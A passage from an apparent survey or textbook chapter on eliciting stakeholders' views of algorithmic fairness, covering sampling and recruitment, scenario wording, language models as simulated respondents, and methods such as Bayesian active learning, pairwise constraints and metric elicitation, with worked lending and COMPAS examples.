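Once a developer knows which parts of a definition stakeholders can settle, the developer lists the people the system affects and how it affects them, decides which groups the sample must contain, recruits participants, and writes a description of the decision for them to judge. The choices made at each step, before anyone answers a question, can change the result.

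### Who bears which error

Published lists of stakeholders usually name roles. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, cite one that includes data scientists, developers, business sponsors and regulators, and another that includes decision-makers, end users and the people affected. Such lists make it harder to forget someone, but most fairness definitions are about errors, so the developer also needs to know who bears the cost of each one. For the lender with groups A and B, the list could start like this:

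| | The lender refuses someone who would repay | The lender approves someone who would not |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Goes without, or borrows elsewhere at a higher price | Takes on a debt they can't pay |
| The lender | Loses the interest | Loses part of the loan |
| Other borrowers | Notice little | May pay higher interest to cover the loss |
| The loan officer | Has to explain the refusal | Has to collect the debt |

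Other borrowers play no part in the decision but may help pay for its mistakes. The table also shows that approval can hurt an applicant. Equal opportunity covers only the errors in the first column, and a developer who asked only refused applicants would have little reason to consider the errors in the second column.

A study needs respondents from each of these groups. It also needs enough respondents from each group that the definition compares, since three women's answers can't show whether women and men want different things.

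### What each group brings

The people a system makes decisions about have the strongest claim to be heard, but they also have a stake in the answer. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which crowdworkers judged an algorithm for awarding a qualification on the platform where they worked. The workers rated the algorithm less fair when it decided against them. A lender could reduce this bias by asking applicants for their views before they learn their own result.

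Professionals know what an organization can do in practice. When Sarkar and Liem (2024), in *It's the most fair thing to do*, prepared a study of hiring in the Netherlands, five professionals told them that employers could not track how rejected applicants fared. Data protection law also stops employers from keeping applicants' information without consent. An employer therefore can't count the good candidates it wrongly rejected, which rules out several definitions of fairness unless someone supplies a substitute for the missing outcomes. A survey of job applicants would probably not have revealed this. However, professionals work for one of the parties.

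Developers know what the data contain and what a model can do with them, but they may not think about fairness in terms of outcomes. *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2023) reports on focus groups with nine developers at three large US companies. The developers described fairness mainly as a matter of process, from business requirements and data collection to the handling of the model's output. The study was a small pilot, and each group consisted of colleagues, who may share habits. Even so, a questionnaire that offers only outcome formulas could miss what developers care about.

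Members of the general public are the easiest to recruit and the closest to Konow's impartial spectators. They are a natural choice for learning what citizens would accept from their courts, but they are a poor stand-in for defendants, and most know little about how the decision is made. A developer who asks several groups should report their answers separately, because people also disagree about how much weight each group should get.

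### Evidence that respondents differ

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 329 US residents whether a bail algorithm modelled on COMPAS could fairly use each of eight facts about a defendant, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating rose by 0.236 points with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in total. For juvenile records, the total difference was about 1.5 points. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than otherwise similar respondents did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower.

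All the political groups ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, so they disagreed mostly about where in that order to put the cutoff, which a list of permitted features has to set. In the fitted model, a very liberal respondent under 25 with none of the other listed characteristics rates juvenile misdemeanours at 3.4, below the midpoint of 4. An otherwise identical but very conservative respondent rates them at 5.0. A rule that permitted every feature rated above the midpoint would produce different lists for these two people.

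The result about bail hearings is less secure than the one about politics. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and the analysis by feature estimated 80 coefficients, of which about four would look significant by chance even if no feature had any effect. The result also can't show that attending a hearing changes people's views, because people who attend hearings differ from others in many ways.

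Age, gender, race and education predicted very little. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also cite Albach and Wright, who examined 4,536 possible links between demographics and such ratings across six kinds of decision and found 21 significant. A panel balanced by age, gender and race may therefore still be unbalanced in the characteristics that matter most for these ratings.

Race does matter for some questions, though. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, showed 1,193 US residents an algorithm for hiring or bail. Depending on the version, it treated groups equally, favoured historically marginalized groups or favoured privileged ones. A control version did not specify how it treated groups. Respondents of every political leaning and race approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring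 privileged groups, but they disagreed about favouring marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported such an algorithm more than conservatives did, and in bail, non-white respondents rated it higher than white respondents did.

These splits were modest. In hiring, the type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings that other factors left unexplained, while its interaction with politics accounted for only 2%. So an unbalanced sample would probably still have shown which option was least popular, but it could easily have given a misleading result for the contested one.

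People's occupations may also affect their answers. Sarkar and Liem interviewed 17 people who worked in recruitment, management, organizational psychology or diversity programmes, for an average of 75 minutes each. The participants rated five definitions from 1 to 5 for clarity, fairness and ability to improve gender diversity.

- Demographic parity divided them. In the example, 70 men and 30 women applied and the employer selected 30% of each, which left only nine women. Some participants objected to this, and others to considering gender at all.
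- Equal opportunity got mostly low ratings for fairness, because it relied on whom an earlier selection committee had chosen and so could copy that committee's bias.
- Calibration confused most of them.
- Individual fairness and the simple version of counterfactual fairness got the best ratings for fairness, but many participants doubted that either would improve diversity or work in practice.

In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, most lay participants' choices fitted demographic parity. The two studies differed in more than their participants, so they only tentatively suggest that professionals and the public want different things. Srivastava and colleagues asked about reoffending and skin cancer rather than hiring, and showed competing models side by side, whereas Sarkar and Liem presented one definition at a time.

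Yokota and Nakao, who work at Fujitsu, asked 837 US crowdworkers to make twenty choices, each between two hypothetical job-matching models. From these choices they estimated how much each person valued seven measures of performance and fairness, and then grouped people with similar values into five clusters. The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, had no marked preference about fairness. One favoured specificity, the share of unhired applicants whom the model correctly predicts as unhired. The other favoured precision, the share of predicted hires whom employers did hire. The remaining 92 people, in clusters of 41, 29 and 22, had distinct views on the fairness measures, and those views conflicted.

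To relate clusters to demographics, Yokota and Nakao used lift, which is the share of a cluster with some characteristic divided by the share of the whole sample with it. In the cluster of 41 participants, 56% had programmed for more than five years, compared with 35.5% of the sample, a lift of 1.58. This cluster favoured equal opportunity and the selection of applicants with high expertise, so experienced programmers tended to want applicants' experience to be considered. Other lifts are based on only a few people. The cluster of 29 has a lift of 1.88 for non-white participants because it contained six of them when about three would be expected.

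The study's sample is a bigger limitation than its statistics. The system ranks job seekers, but every participant had a job, and 95% said they had developed a machine learning model. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) defines "affected individuals" as people who are subject to AI decisions and have no training or professional experience in AI. Few of the participants would fit that definition. Many of the choice experiments rely on similar convenience samples.

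### Recruiting enough of the right people

Small groups are hard to study in a general sample. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues calculated that they needed 260 respondents to detect a medium difference (0.5 standard deviations) between the majority and a group that makes up 15% of the sample, or 39 people. If the group makes up 5%, a sample of 274 contains 14 of its members, enough to detect only a large difference (0.8 standard deviations).

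Deliberately recruiting equal numbers from two groups makes a comparison between them about as precise with fewer people. The precision depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This sum is about 0.030 both for groups of 39 and 221, which take 260 people, and for two groups of 66, which take 132. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used the recruitment platform's filters to find more conservatives, former jurors, crime victims and people who had been to prison, but their final sample was still 51% liberal and 60% had a degree, compared with 33% and 30% of the US public.

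People also drop out. Sarkar and Liem contacted just over 80 professionals, of whom 48 replied and 21 agreed to an interview, and four of those 21 lacked hands-on experience. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about a medical model. Of the 380 people who started it, only 85 finished and passed every attention and consistency check. Strict checks remove careless answers, but they also favour people with time and patience, so they may exclude someone like a loan applicant with two jobs.

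### Writing the scenario

Respondents judge the decision as the scenario describes it, and they fill any gaps with their own assumptions. A description for the lender might read as follows, with all figures invented except the repayment rates. The loans are for urgent costs such as car repairs. Of every 100 applicants in each group, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay, mainly because people in B have less secure jobs. Applicants the bank wrongly refuses usually borrow elsewhere at twice the interest. When the bank wrongly approves someone, that person falls into debt and the bank loses half the loan. Loan officers currently make the decisions, approving 80% of the applicants who would repay in A and 65% in B.

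Without the repayment figures, many respondents would presumably assume that the groups are alike and regard any gap as discrimination. Tong and colleagues tested a similar case. Their participants, most of whom had some technical training, rated three versions of a cancer-detection model for two racial groups. When participants were not told how accurate a separate model for each group would be, they rated a version with equal accuracy highest. When they were given different figures, such as 88% for one group and 78% for the other, the version that kept those figures got the highest average rating. It clearly beat a version with 83% for both groups and, less clearly, one with 88% for both.

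The last result is strange, because 88% for both groups makes nobody worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the first figures they saw as a reference point. If so, people are more likely to accept a difference when it is stated without comment, and more likely to favour equality when it is left out. Giving a reason for the difference may help. When the group with the higher accuracy also had three or twenty times as much training data, participants no longer significantly preferred to keep the gap. These results concern accuracy rather than base rates, but a lender who states that 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay should expect a similar effect.

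The description has to include the stakes because people trade fairness against accuracy differently when more depends on the result. Srivastava and colleagues found that participants favored accuracy over fairness more for predicting cancer than for predicting flu symptoms. The description also has to identify who gains and loses from each error, or respondents won't know whose interests to consider. Some of Sarkar and Liem's participants asked whether to judge fairness to applicants or to the organization.

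It is easy to forget that the alternative to an algorithm is a human decision-maker. A respondent who calls a bail algorithm unfair may be comparing it with an ideal judge rather than with the judges defendants actually face. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people prefer humans or algorithms. In one study, people preferred human decisions for evaluating work but had no preference for assigning it. In another, people preferred algorithms for high-stakes decisions in health and justice.

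Sarkar and Liem avoided the issue by attributing the choices in their scenario to "a previous selection committee" instead of an algorithm. But participants then wanted to know why the committee had chosen as it did, and a few would not rate equal opportunity without knowing.

Vague names for groups also cause trouble, because two respondents could give the same rating to different policies. Lima and colleagues deliberately wrote "historically marginalized groups" without naming any, and then asked whom people had in mind. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people with low incomes. Naming the groups solves this but lets respondents' feelings about those groups affect their answers, which is why Tong and colleagues used "Race A" and "Race B". Lima and colleagues also told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had a history of injustice,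 but this made no significant difference to how they rated the algorithms.

Trying out the wording on a few people first catches some of these problems. For instance, after a pilot with eight students, Tong and colleagues added a statement that the make-up of the population was unknown, because it was unclear whether the training data reflected it. Larger tests of comprehension and framing come later.

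### Language models as substitute respondents

Since recruitment is slow and expensive, some researchers have a language model answer as if it were a person of a given age, income or political leaning. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for judgments of fairness. They asked seven models the questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items among four pirates. Some questions were about whether the respondent's share was acceptable, and others were about whether the respondent would swap it for someone else's.

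The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched them 61% of the time. People disagree with one another on these questions, so no model could have matched everyone. But the models' most frequent answer also differed from the most common human answer on 18% to 40% of the questions. The models and people agreed most often about very large and very small shares, where people also agreed with one another.

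The models were also stricter than people about whether their share was acceptable. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Some people made swaps that left them worse off but helped someone else, which most of the models never did.

Adjusting the models didn't solve the problem. Personas meant to make them generous or selfish had no consistent effect. When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, one learned to repeat the most common answer and the other became much worse at the questions about swaps. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with older models. Even with a persona focused on reducing inequality, GPT-4o chose the most equal division in only about 17% of its responses, and the other models hardly ever did. Choosing between error rates differs from dividing treasure,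 but models may do badly at it too, because they did worst on contested questions and people also disagree about error rates.

A simulated panel could also easily show a disagreement between groups, such as judges and defendants, that doesn't exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review a test of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

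Simulation is least reliable for some of the people hardest to recruit. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. According to the summary in *StereoTales* (2026), the models misrepresented groups and understated the variety within them even when they matched the overall average. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites evidence that models represent adults aged 65 or older especially poorly by default. *Necessary for What?* (2026) adds that models may understate variety more than measured for small groups and for combinations of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority, because surveys include too few such people to check.

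Simulating respondents more accurately requires data from real people. Hullman and colleagues describe simulated respondents built from long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a team that interviews the applicants at length can ask them about fairness directly.

A more practical method is statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct a larger simulated one. Suppose 200 applicants rate a definition at 4.5 on average, and the model predicts an average of 3.6 for the same 200. The developer then adds the difference, 0.9, to the model's average for 5,000 other applicants. Hullman and colleagues explain that under explicit assumptions this avoids bias and can give a more precise estimate than the human sample alone, though the gain may be small if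 the model predicts badly. Because the correction depends on who is in the human sample, the developer needs respondents from any group for which the model's errors are different.

Language models are safer to use for preparing a study, but they don't do every part of that well. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used a model to predict which groups would be underrepresented in a survey after a hurricane, and the predicted ranking barely matched the actual one (a correlation of 0.12). Checking the wording of questions looks more promising. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that simulates respondents from different demographic groups and lets researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether each group would understand a question as intended. A false alarm then leads only to some unnecessary rewriting, and real people still answer the questions.

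## Inferring a definition from people's judgements

Few people have seen a formula for fairness, so several methods ask respondents to judge concrete examples rather than choose between formulas. The researcher then infers a definition that fits their judgements.

### Judging which of two algorithms is more discriminatory

In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, each test showed pictures of ten people, with colours marking each person's gender and whether they were white or black. It also showed what really happened to each person, for example whether a defendant reoffended, and what two hypothetical algorithms had predicted. Both algorithms were equally accurate overall, so neither could look worse just for making more mistakes. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory and explained why in writing. After at most 20 tests, the researchers calculated which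 of four definitions best fitted the person's choices. Two were demographic parity and false discovery parity, the form of predictive parity that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. The others were error parity, which compares the groups' shares of wrong predictions, and false negative parity, which in the crime scenario compares the shares of reoffenders whom the algorithm missed.

To compare two algorithms under one definition, the researchers needed a number for how unequally each algorithm treats the groups. They used the generalized entropy index, a measure of inequality:

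E = (1/2N) × Σ [(b_G/μ)² − 1]

N is the number of groups, b_G is the relevant share in group G, μ is the average of those shares, and the sum runs over the groups. For two groups with shares μ(1 + d) and μ(1 − d), the index simplifies to d²/2. The lender's approval rates of 62% and 41% average 51.5%, so d is 0.204 and the index is 0.021. The index is 0 when the rates are equal and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when one group gets all the approvals.

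The index depends on relative gaps, as the four-fifths rule does, so approval rates of 6.2% and 4.1% also give 0.021. It also depends on whether the researcher counts errors or correct predictions. If an algorithm is wrong about 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the index is 0.056 for the error rates but only 0.002 for the rates of correct predictions.

The researchers also needed a model of how people answer, because someone who believes in a definition will not apply it perfectly every time. They assumed that a person who holds definition h chooses algorithm 1 as the more discriminatory with probability

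P(choose 1 | h) = exp(E₁) / [exp(E₁) + exp(E₂)],

where E₁ and E₂ are the two algorithms' indices under h. This function, the softmax, gives 50% when the indices are equal and a higher probability the further E₁ exceeds E₂. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as one reasonable choice among many.

### One update, step by step

Suppose algorithm 1 has an index of 0.40 and algorithm 2 an index of 0.05 under demographic parity. The values are reversed under false negative parity, and the algorithms tie under the other two definitions. A person who judges fairness by demographic parity chooses algorithm 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.35), or about 0.59.

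Before the first test, each definition has a probability of 0.25. If the participant chooses algorithm 1, Bayes' rule multiplies each definition's probability by the probability of that answer and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For demographic parity this gives

(0.25 × 0.59) / [0.25 × (0.59 + 0.41 + 0.50 + 0.50)] = 0.29.

| Definition | Probability of choosing algorithm 1 | Before | After one answer | After 20 such answers |
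|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| False negative parity | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 | under 0.01 |
| Error parity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| False discovery parity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A single answer changes little because the response model includes a lot of noise. With two groups, an index of 0.40 corresponds to rates such as 95% and 5%, and an index of 0.05 to rates such as 66% and 34%. Even when two algorithms differ this much, the model gives a firm believer in demographic parity a 41% chance of choosing the less equal one.

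The researchers counted a definition as a confident match if its probability exceeded 80%. On 20 tests like this one, a participant would have to choose algorithm 1 at least 17 times to be a confident match for demographic parity. With 16, the probability is only 74%. A confident match means that a definition fits much better than the other three, but it may still fit poorly.

Many of the 9,262 possible tests would reveal little because the four definitions favour the same answer. The experiment therefore used active learning, which selects each new question based on the answers so far. The program picks the test expected to most increase the sum of the squares of the four definitions' probabilities. This sum is 0.25 when all the definitions are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. The test in the example would raise it from 0.25 to 0.254 on average, while a test on which the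 algorithms tie under every definition would not raise it.

In simulations, one definition stood out after only about 20 adaptive tests, compared with at least 600 random ones. However, the simulated participants followed the response model exactly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that active learning does no better than random questions, and sometimes does worse, when people's preferences or answers are very unstable. The success of active learning also depends on whether the researcher has assumed the right kind of preference.

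### Why demographic parity won

Srivastava and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers for each of two scenarios, one about crime and one about skin cancer. They predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that most answers about crime would fit equal false negative or false positive rates and that most answers about skin cancer would fit equal accuracy, but both predictions were wrong.

| Confident matches | Demographic parity | Error parity | False discovery parity | False negative parity | None |
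|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime risk | 80% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Skin cancer risk | 73% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Many of the participants' written explanations fit their classification. A typical complaint from the demographic parity group was that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend, which is about the predictions and not whether they were right. One participant who matched no definition cited false negatives in some tests and accuracy in others.

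Some later studies contradict the result, and the design also allows other explanations. For example, the list of candidate definitions omitted false positive parity, which compares how often the algorithm wrongly flags people in each group who would not reoffend, even though ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was about this disparity. An algorithm that flags more people in one group will often wrongly flag more people in that group too, so some participants who objected to false positives may have been counted as favouring demographic parity.

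In a second experiment, with 50 participants per scenario, Srivastava and colleagues added false positive parity to the list of definitions but removed demographic parity. In the crime scenario, 32% of participants matched false positive parity, 18% matched false negative parity and 50% matched none of the definitions. In the cancer scenario, 28% matched error parity, 18% matched false positive parity, 2% matched false discovery parity and 52% matched none. The researchers take the large unmatched shares as support for their original finding. This is reasonable, because people who hold demographic parity should be hard to classify without it, but about half of the participants matched another definition. Neither experiment compared demographic parity, which had the most support in the first, directly with false positive parity, which had the most support overall in the second.

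Another explanation is that demographic parity is the easiest definition to apply. Participants can check it by counting predictions, whereas the other three require comparing predictions with outcomes, sometimes within very small groups. The researchers therefore ran a smaller version that displayed the relevant rates. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 participants for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The paper calls both results majorities, but 9 of 20 is 45%, and the drop from 73% is larger than chance would usually produce. So ease of use probably doesn't explain the crime result, but it may explain part of the cancer result.

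All of these tests held accuracy equal, so they can't show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness. To study this tradeoff, a separate survey offered participants three algorithms. The first was correct for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of each. Participants gave more weight to overall accuracy when the predictions would determine prison sentences rather than bail, and when they concerned cancer rather than flu.

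The survey doesn't fully distinguish a preference for accuracy from concern for the group that does worse. The third algorithm is perfectly equal but gives women worse results than either of the others. Someone who cares most about women's results should choose the second algorithm, and should prefer even the very unequal first algorithm to the third.

### Dividing a loan between two applicants

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested fairness definitions that concern individuals rather than groups. US crowdworkers read about a loan officer dividing $50,000 between two applicants and rated the fairness of three divisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, giving half to each, or dividing the money in proportion to their repayment rates.

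The experiment compared three definitions:

- Individual fairness requires similar amounts for similar applicants. It always permits an equal split. Whether it permits the other divisions depends on how one measures similarity.
- Meritocratic fairness, from work by Joseph and others, never favours a worse applicant over a better one. It permits all three divisions.
- Calibrated fairness, which Yang Liu and co-authors proposed in 2017, selects people in proportion to their merit. It permits only the proportional division. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with calibration within groups.

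Participants who believed in meritocratic fairness should therefore rate all three divisions about equally, whereas those who believed in calibrated fairness should prefer the proportional one. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. The table's last column shows what the original formula for calibrated fairness would give if the applicants' repayments are independent. That formula compares the chance that only the first applicant repays with the chance that only the second does. Saxena and colleagues simplified it to the proportional version because they found that more intuitive.

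| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Original formula |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | $27,500 and $22,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | $38,889 and $11,111 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | $49,390 and $610 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | $50,000 and $0 |

In the first experiment, 200 participants knew only the applicants' repayment rates. They rated the proportional division as fairer than an equal split for every pair of rates except 55% and 50%. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate for the two pairs with the closest rates, but not for the two with the rates furthest apart. Saxena and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer calibrated fairness.

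That conclusion is a little too specific. The proportional division always lies between the other two, so people who simply like a compromise would prefer it as well. People preferred it except where it came close to one of the alternatives. It is within $1,200 of an equal split for the first pair, and gives the stronger applicant most of the money for the last two. The results also don't support the original formula, which gives the whole loan to one person for the last pair.

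Two further experiments, each with 1,800 participants, added the applicants' race or gender. The proportional division remained popular, but the choice between the other two depended on the race or gender of the applicant with the higher repayment rate. With rates of 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, participants rated giving everything to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split if that applicant was black, but the ratings did not differ significantly if the applicant was white. With rates of 70% and 40%, they preferred the equal split only if the stronger applicant was white. The gender experiment produced the same pattern, with women in place of black applicants and men in place of white ones.

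Saxena and colleagues read this as support for affirmative action, although some participants may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Either way, none of the three definitions can represent the pattern, because race and gender make no difference under any of them once the repayment rates are known. The experiment could detect the pattern only because it varied an attribute that the definitions leave out.

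### Turning judgements about pairs into constraints

Jung and colleagues turn people's comparisons of two individuals into constraints on model training. For each pair, a respondent can require equal treatment, require that one person do at least as well as the other, or leave the pair unconstrained.

"Doing well" here means having a high probability of a favourable prediction, since the method allows a model that decides partly at random. Let h(x) be 1 if the model gives person x a favourable prediction and 0 otherwise. The learner solves this problem:

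Minimize the model's error rate, subject to

E[h(xᵢ)] − E[h(xⱼ)] ≤ αᵢⱼ + γ for every ordered pair (i, j), and

Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ / |A| ≤ η.

E[h(xᵢ)] is person i's probability of a favourable prediction, and wᵢⱼ is the share of respondents who think that j must do at least as well as i. |A| is the number of ordered pairs that respondents considered. A difference of up to γ doesn't count as a violation, and αᵢⱼ is the excess beyond γ. The upper limit on the average excess, weighted by wᵢⱼ, is η.

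Jung and colleagues illustrate the budget with tennis players. After an umpire penalized Serena Williams at the 2018 US Open, the former player James Blake wrote that he had said worse without a penalty. Suppose half the respondents think that Williams should do at least as well as Blake, and 70% think she should do at least as well as John McEnroe. Williams avoids a penalty 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. Three players make six ordered pairs, so with γ = 0 the weighted average excess is

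(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.072.

This exceeds a budget of 0.07. If γ were 0.1, each difference would shrink by 0.1, the average would fall to 0.052, and the same umpire would pass.

The algorithm searches for the best model by simulating a game between two players. One picks a model with few errors. The other sets a penalty for each broken constraint and raises it if the violation persists. The first player's task is then an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others, which standard methods can handle. The average of the models over many rounds approaches the best solution.

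Jung and colleagues prove how close it gets. With n people in the data and upper limits C_λ and C_τ on the prices for the two kinds of constraint, the algorithm needs

T = [(2C_λ√(log n) + C_τ) / ν]²

rounds to bring the error rate within 2ν of the best possible. It may exceed the limit for each pair by (1 + 2ν)/C_λ and the overall budget by (1 + 2ν)/C_τ. For the 5,829 COMPAS records in their experiment, setting ν to 0.05 and both price limits to 20 would require about 7.6 million rounds and allow an overshoot of 0.055. In practice the algorithm settled within about 1,000 rounds. The guarantee also assumes a perfect solution to each classification problem, which real software only approximates.

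A second theorem covers people outside the training data. Violations among them will be about as frequent and as large as in the sample if the samples of people and pairs are large enough for the complexity of the model. The bound guarantees nothing for samples as small as the one in the experiment, where each respondent judged 50 pairs. The published results all come from the records used for training.

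The respondents, 43 undergraduates, saw pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records, with each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history but not whether the person reoffended. For each pair, they answered either that the model should treat the two defendants equally or that it need not. These two answers could still express quite subtle views. For example, a student who thought that police watch minorities more closely could answer that the model should treat a black defendant with two prior offences and a white defendant with one equally.

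The students marked 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs for equal treatment. The researchers trained models on each student's constraints separately, allowing no violations beyond an allowance γ, which they varied. Enforcing the constraints reduced accuracy much more for some students than for others. For some, the model could become much fairer by the student's own standard with only slightly more errors, while for others the algorithm could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random predictions.

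Students who marked more pairs tended to cause more errors, with a correlation of 0.69 when γ was 0.3. But error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students who marked about 16 pairs, even though the full range was only 32% to 50%. The number of marked pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other did not had a weaker correlation with the error rate, at 0.49, although equal treatment must be wrong about one defendant in each such pair. The error rate therefore depended on which defendants a student compared as well as how many pairs the student marked.

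The researchers also combined all the students' constraints and let the model break some of them. The model could reach its lowest error rate while violating the average constraint by only about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. Some of this agreement would occur anyway, because a yes-or-no model that flags half of all defendants already treats about half of random pairs alike.

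Enforcing the students' constraints more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between white and black defendants, though the effect was much smaller for other pairs of racial groups. Jung and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS from these results, because the students were not affected by COMPAS. They suggest asking prison inmates instead.

### Recovering how much each error matters

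Unlike the methods above, metric elicitation shows how many wrongful approvals a person would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. A person compares the results of two classifiers at a time, and an algorithm uses the answers to estimate how much weight the person gives to each kind of error.

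In its simplest form, the method assumes that the person scores a classifier as

score = (1 − a) × TP + a × TN.

For a lender, TP is the share of all applicants whom the classifier correctly approves, TN is the share whom it correctly refuses, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. If an applicant will repay with probability p, approval adds (1 − a)p to the expected score and refusal adds a(1 − p). The best classifier for this person therefore approves every applicant whose p is at least a, so the researcher can find the weight by finding the person's preferred cut-off. Someone who prefers a cut-off of 0.2 considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful approval (0.8/0.2).

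Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, describe the search:

1. Build five classifiers with cut-offs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the person to compare each classifier with the next, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range around the favourite. If the favourite is 0.5, for example, keep 0.25 to 0.75.
4. Repeat with five new cut-offs in that range until it is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and report its midpoint.

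A tolerance of 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 questions, and each halving of the tolerance adds one more round. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do this with a number of questions that grows more slowly. They rely on several assumptions:

- The person cares only about how many predictions of each kind are right or wrong, and not about who receives them or why.
- The person's score is a weighted sum, or a ratio of weighted sums, and more correct predictions always improve it.
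- The person answers correctly unless the two classifiers are almost equally good by that score.
- The developer can estimate each applicant's probability of repaying well, and these probabilities vary smoothly across applicants.

The assumption about wrong answers is the least realistic, because people also misread charts and lose concentration. An early mistake can make the result wrong, because the search never returns to the half of the range it has discarded. In the Bayesian method of Srivastava and colleagues, a mistake lowers a definition's probability, but later answers can raise it again.

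In simulations without such slips, the method recovered weighted sums almost exactly, but it was less accurate with ratios. In one test on real data, the true weights on correct positive and negative predictions in the numerator were 0.60 and 0.40, and the method returned 0.16 and 0.84. The recovered formula still gave scores nearly proportional to the true ones, so it would usually rank classifiers the same way. A developer could use it to choose a classifier, but its weights don't reliably show what the person values.

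Error costs alone say nothing about groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, therefore added the gaps between groups. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the person's dissatisfaction with a classifier is

(1 − λ) × (a₁FNR + a₂FPR) + λ × (b₁|FNR_A − FNR_B| + b₂|FPR_A − FPR_B|).

FNR is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, and FPR is the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The weights a₁ and a₂ show how bad the person considers each error, b₁ and b₂ show how bad they consider each gap between the groups, and λ shows how much gaps matter to them compared with errors. If b₂ is 0, the person's idea of fairness is equal opportunity. If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, their idea is a weighted version of equalized odds.

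The method finds these weights in three stages, because asking about everything at once would mix them up. First, the person compares classifiers that treat the groups identically, so the gaps are zero and the answers depend only on a₁ and a₂. Next, the person compares classifiers that give all members of one group the same prediction, such as approving everyone in group B. This fixes which group has the higher error rate of each kind, and the answers reveal b₁ and b₂. Finally, the person compares classifiers that make random decisions for one group while their error rates for the other vary, which reveals λ.

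The procedure handles more than two groups, but the number of questions grows with the number of pairs of groups. For a yes-or-no decision at the tolerance of 0.001 that Hiranandani and colleagues used in simulations, their formula gives about 550 questions for two groups and about 3,600 for five. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces the number for two groups to about 260, which is still a lot to ask of a loan applicant. The questions would also be strange, such as whether a bank that approves everyone in one group should make more or fewer mistakes in the other. Few people have considered this, and their answers may not reflect how they would judge a realistic bank.

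With simulated respondents, the recovered formula ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost exactly as the true formula did. Default measures such as accuracy matched the true ranking less closely. This confirms that the procedure works if people think in the assumed way. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the procedure to formulas with squared terms, which can make one large gap count for more than two gaps of half the size.

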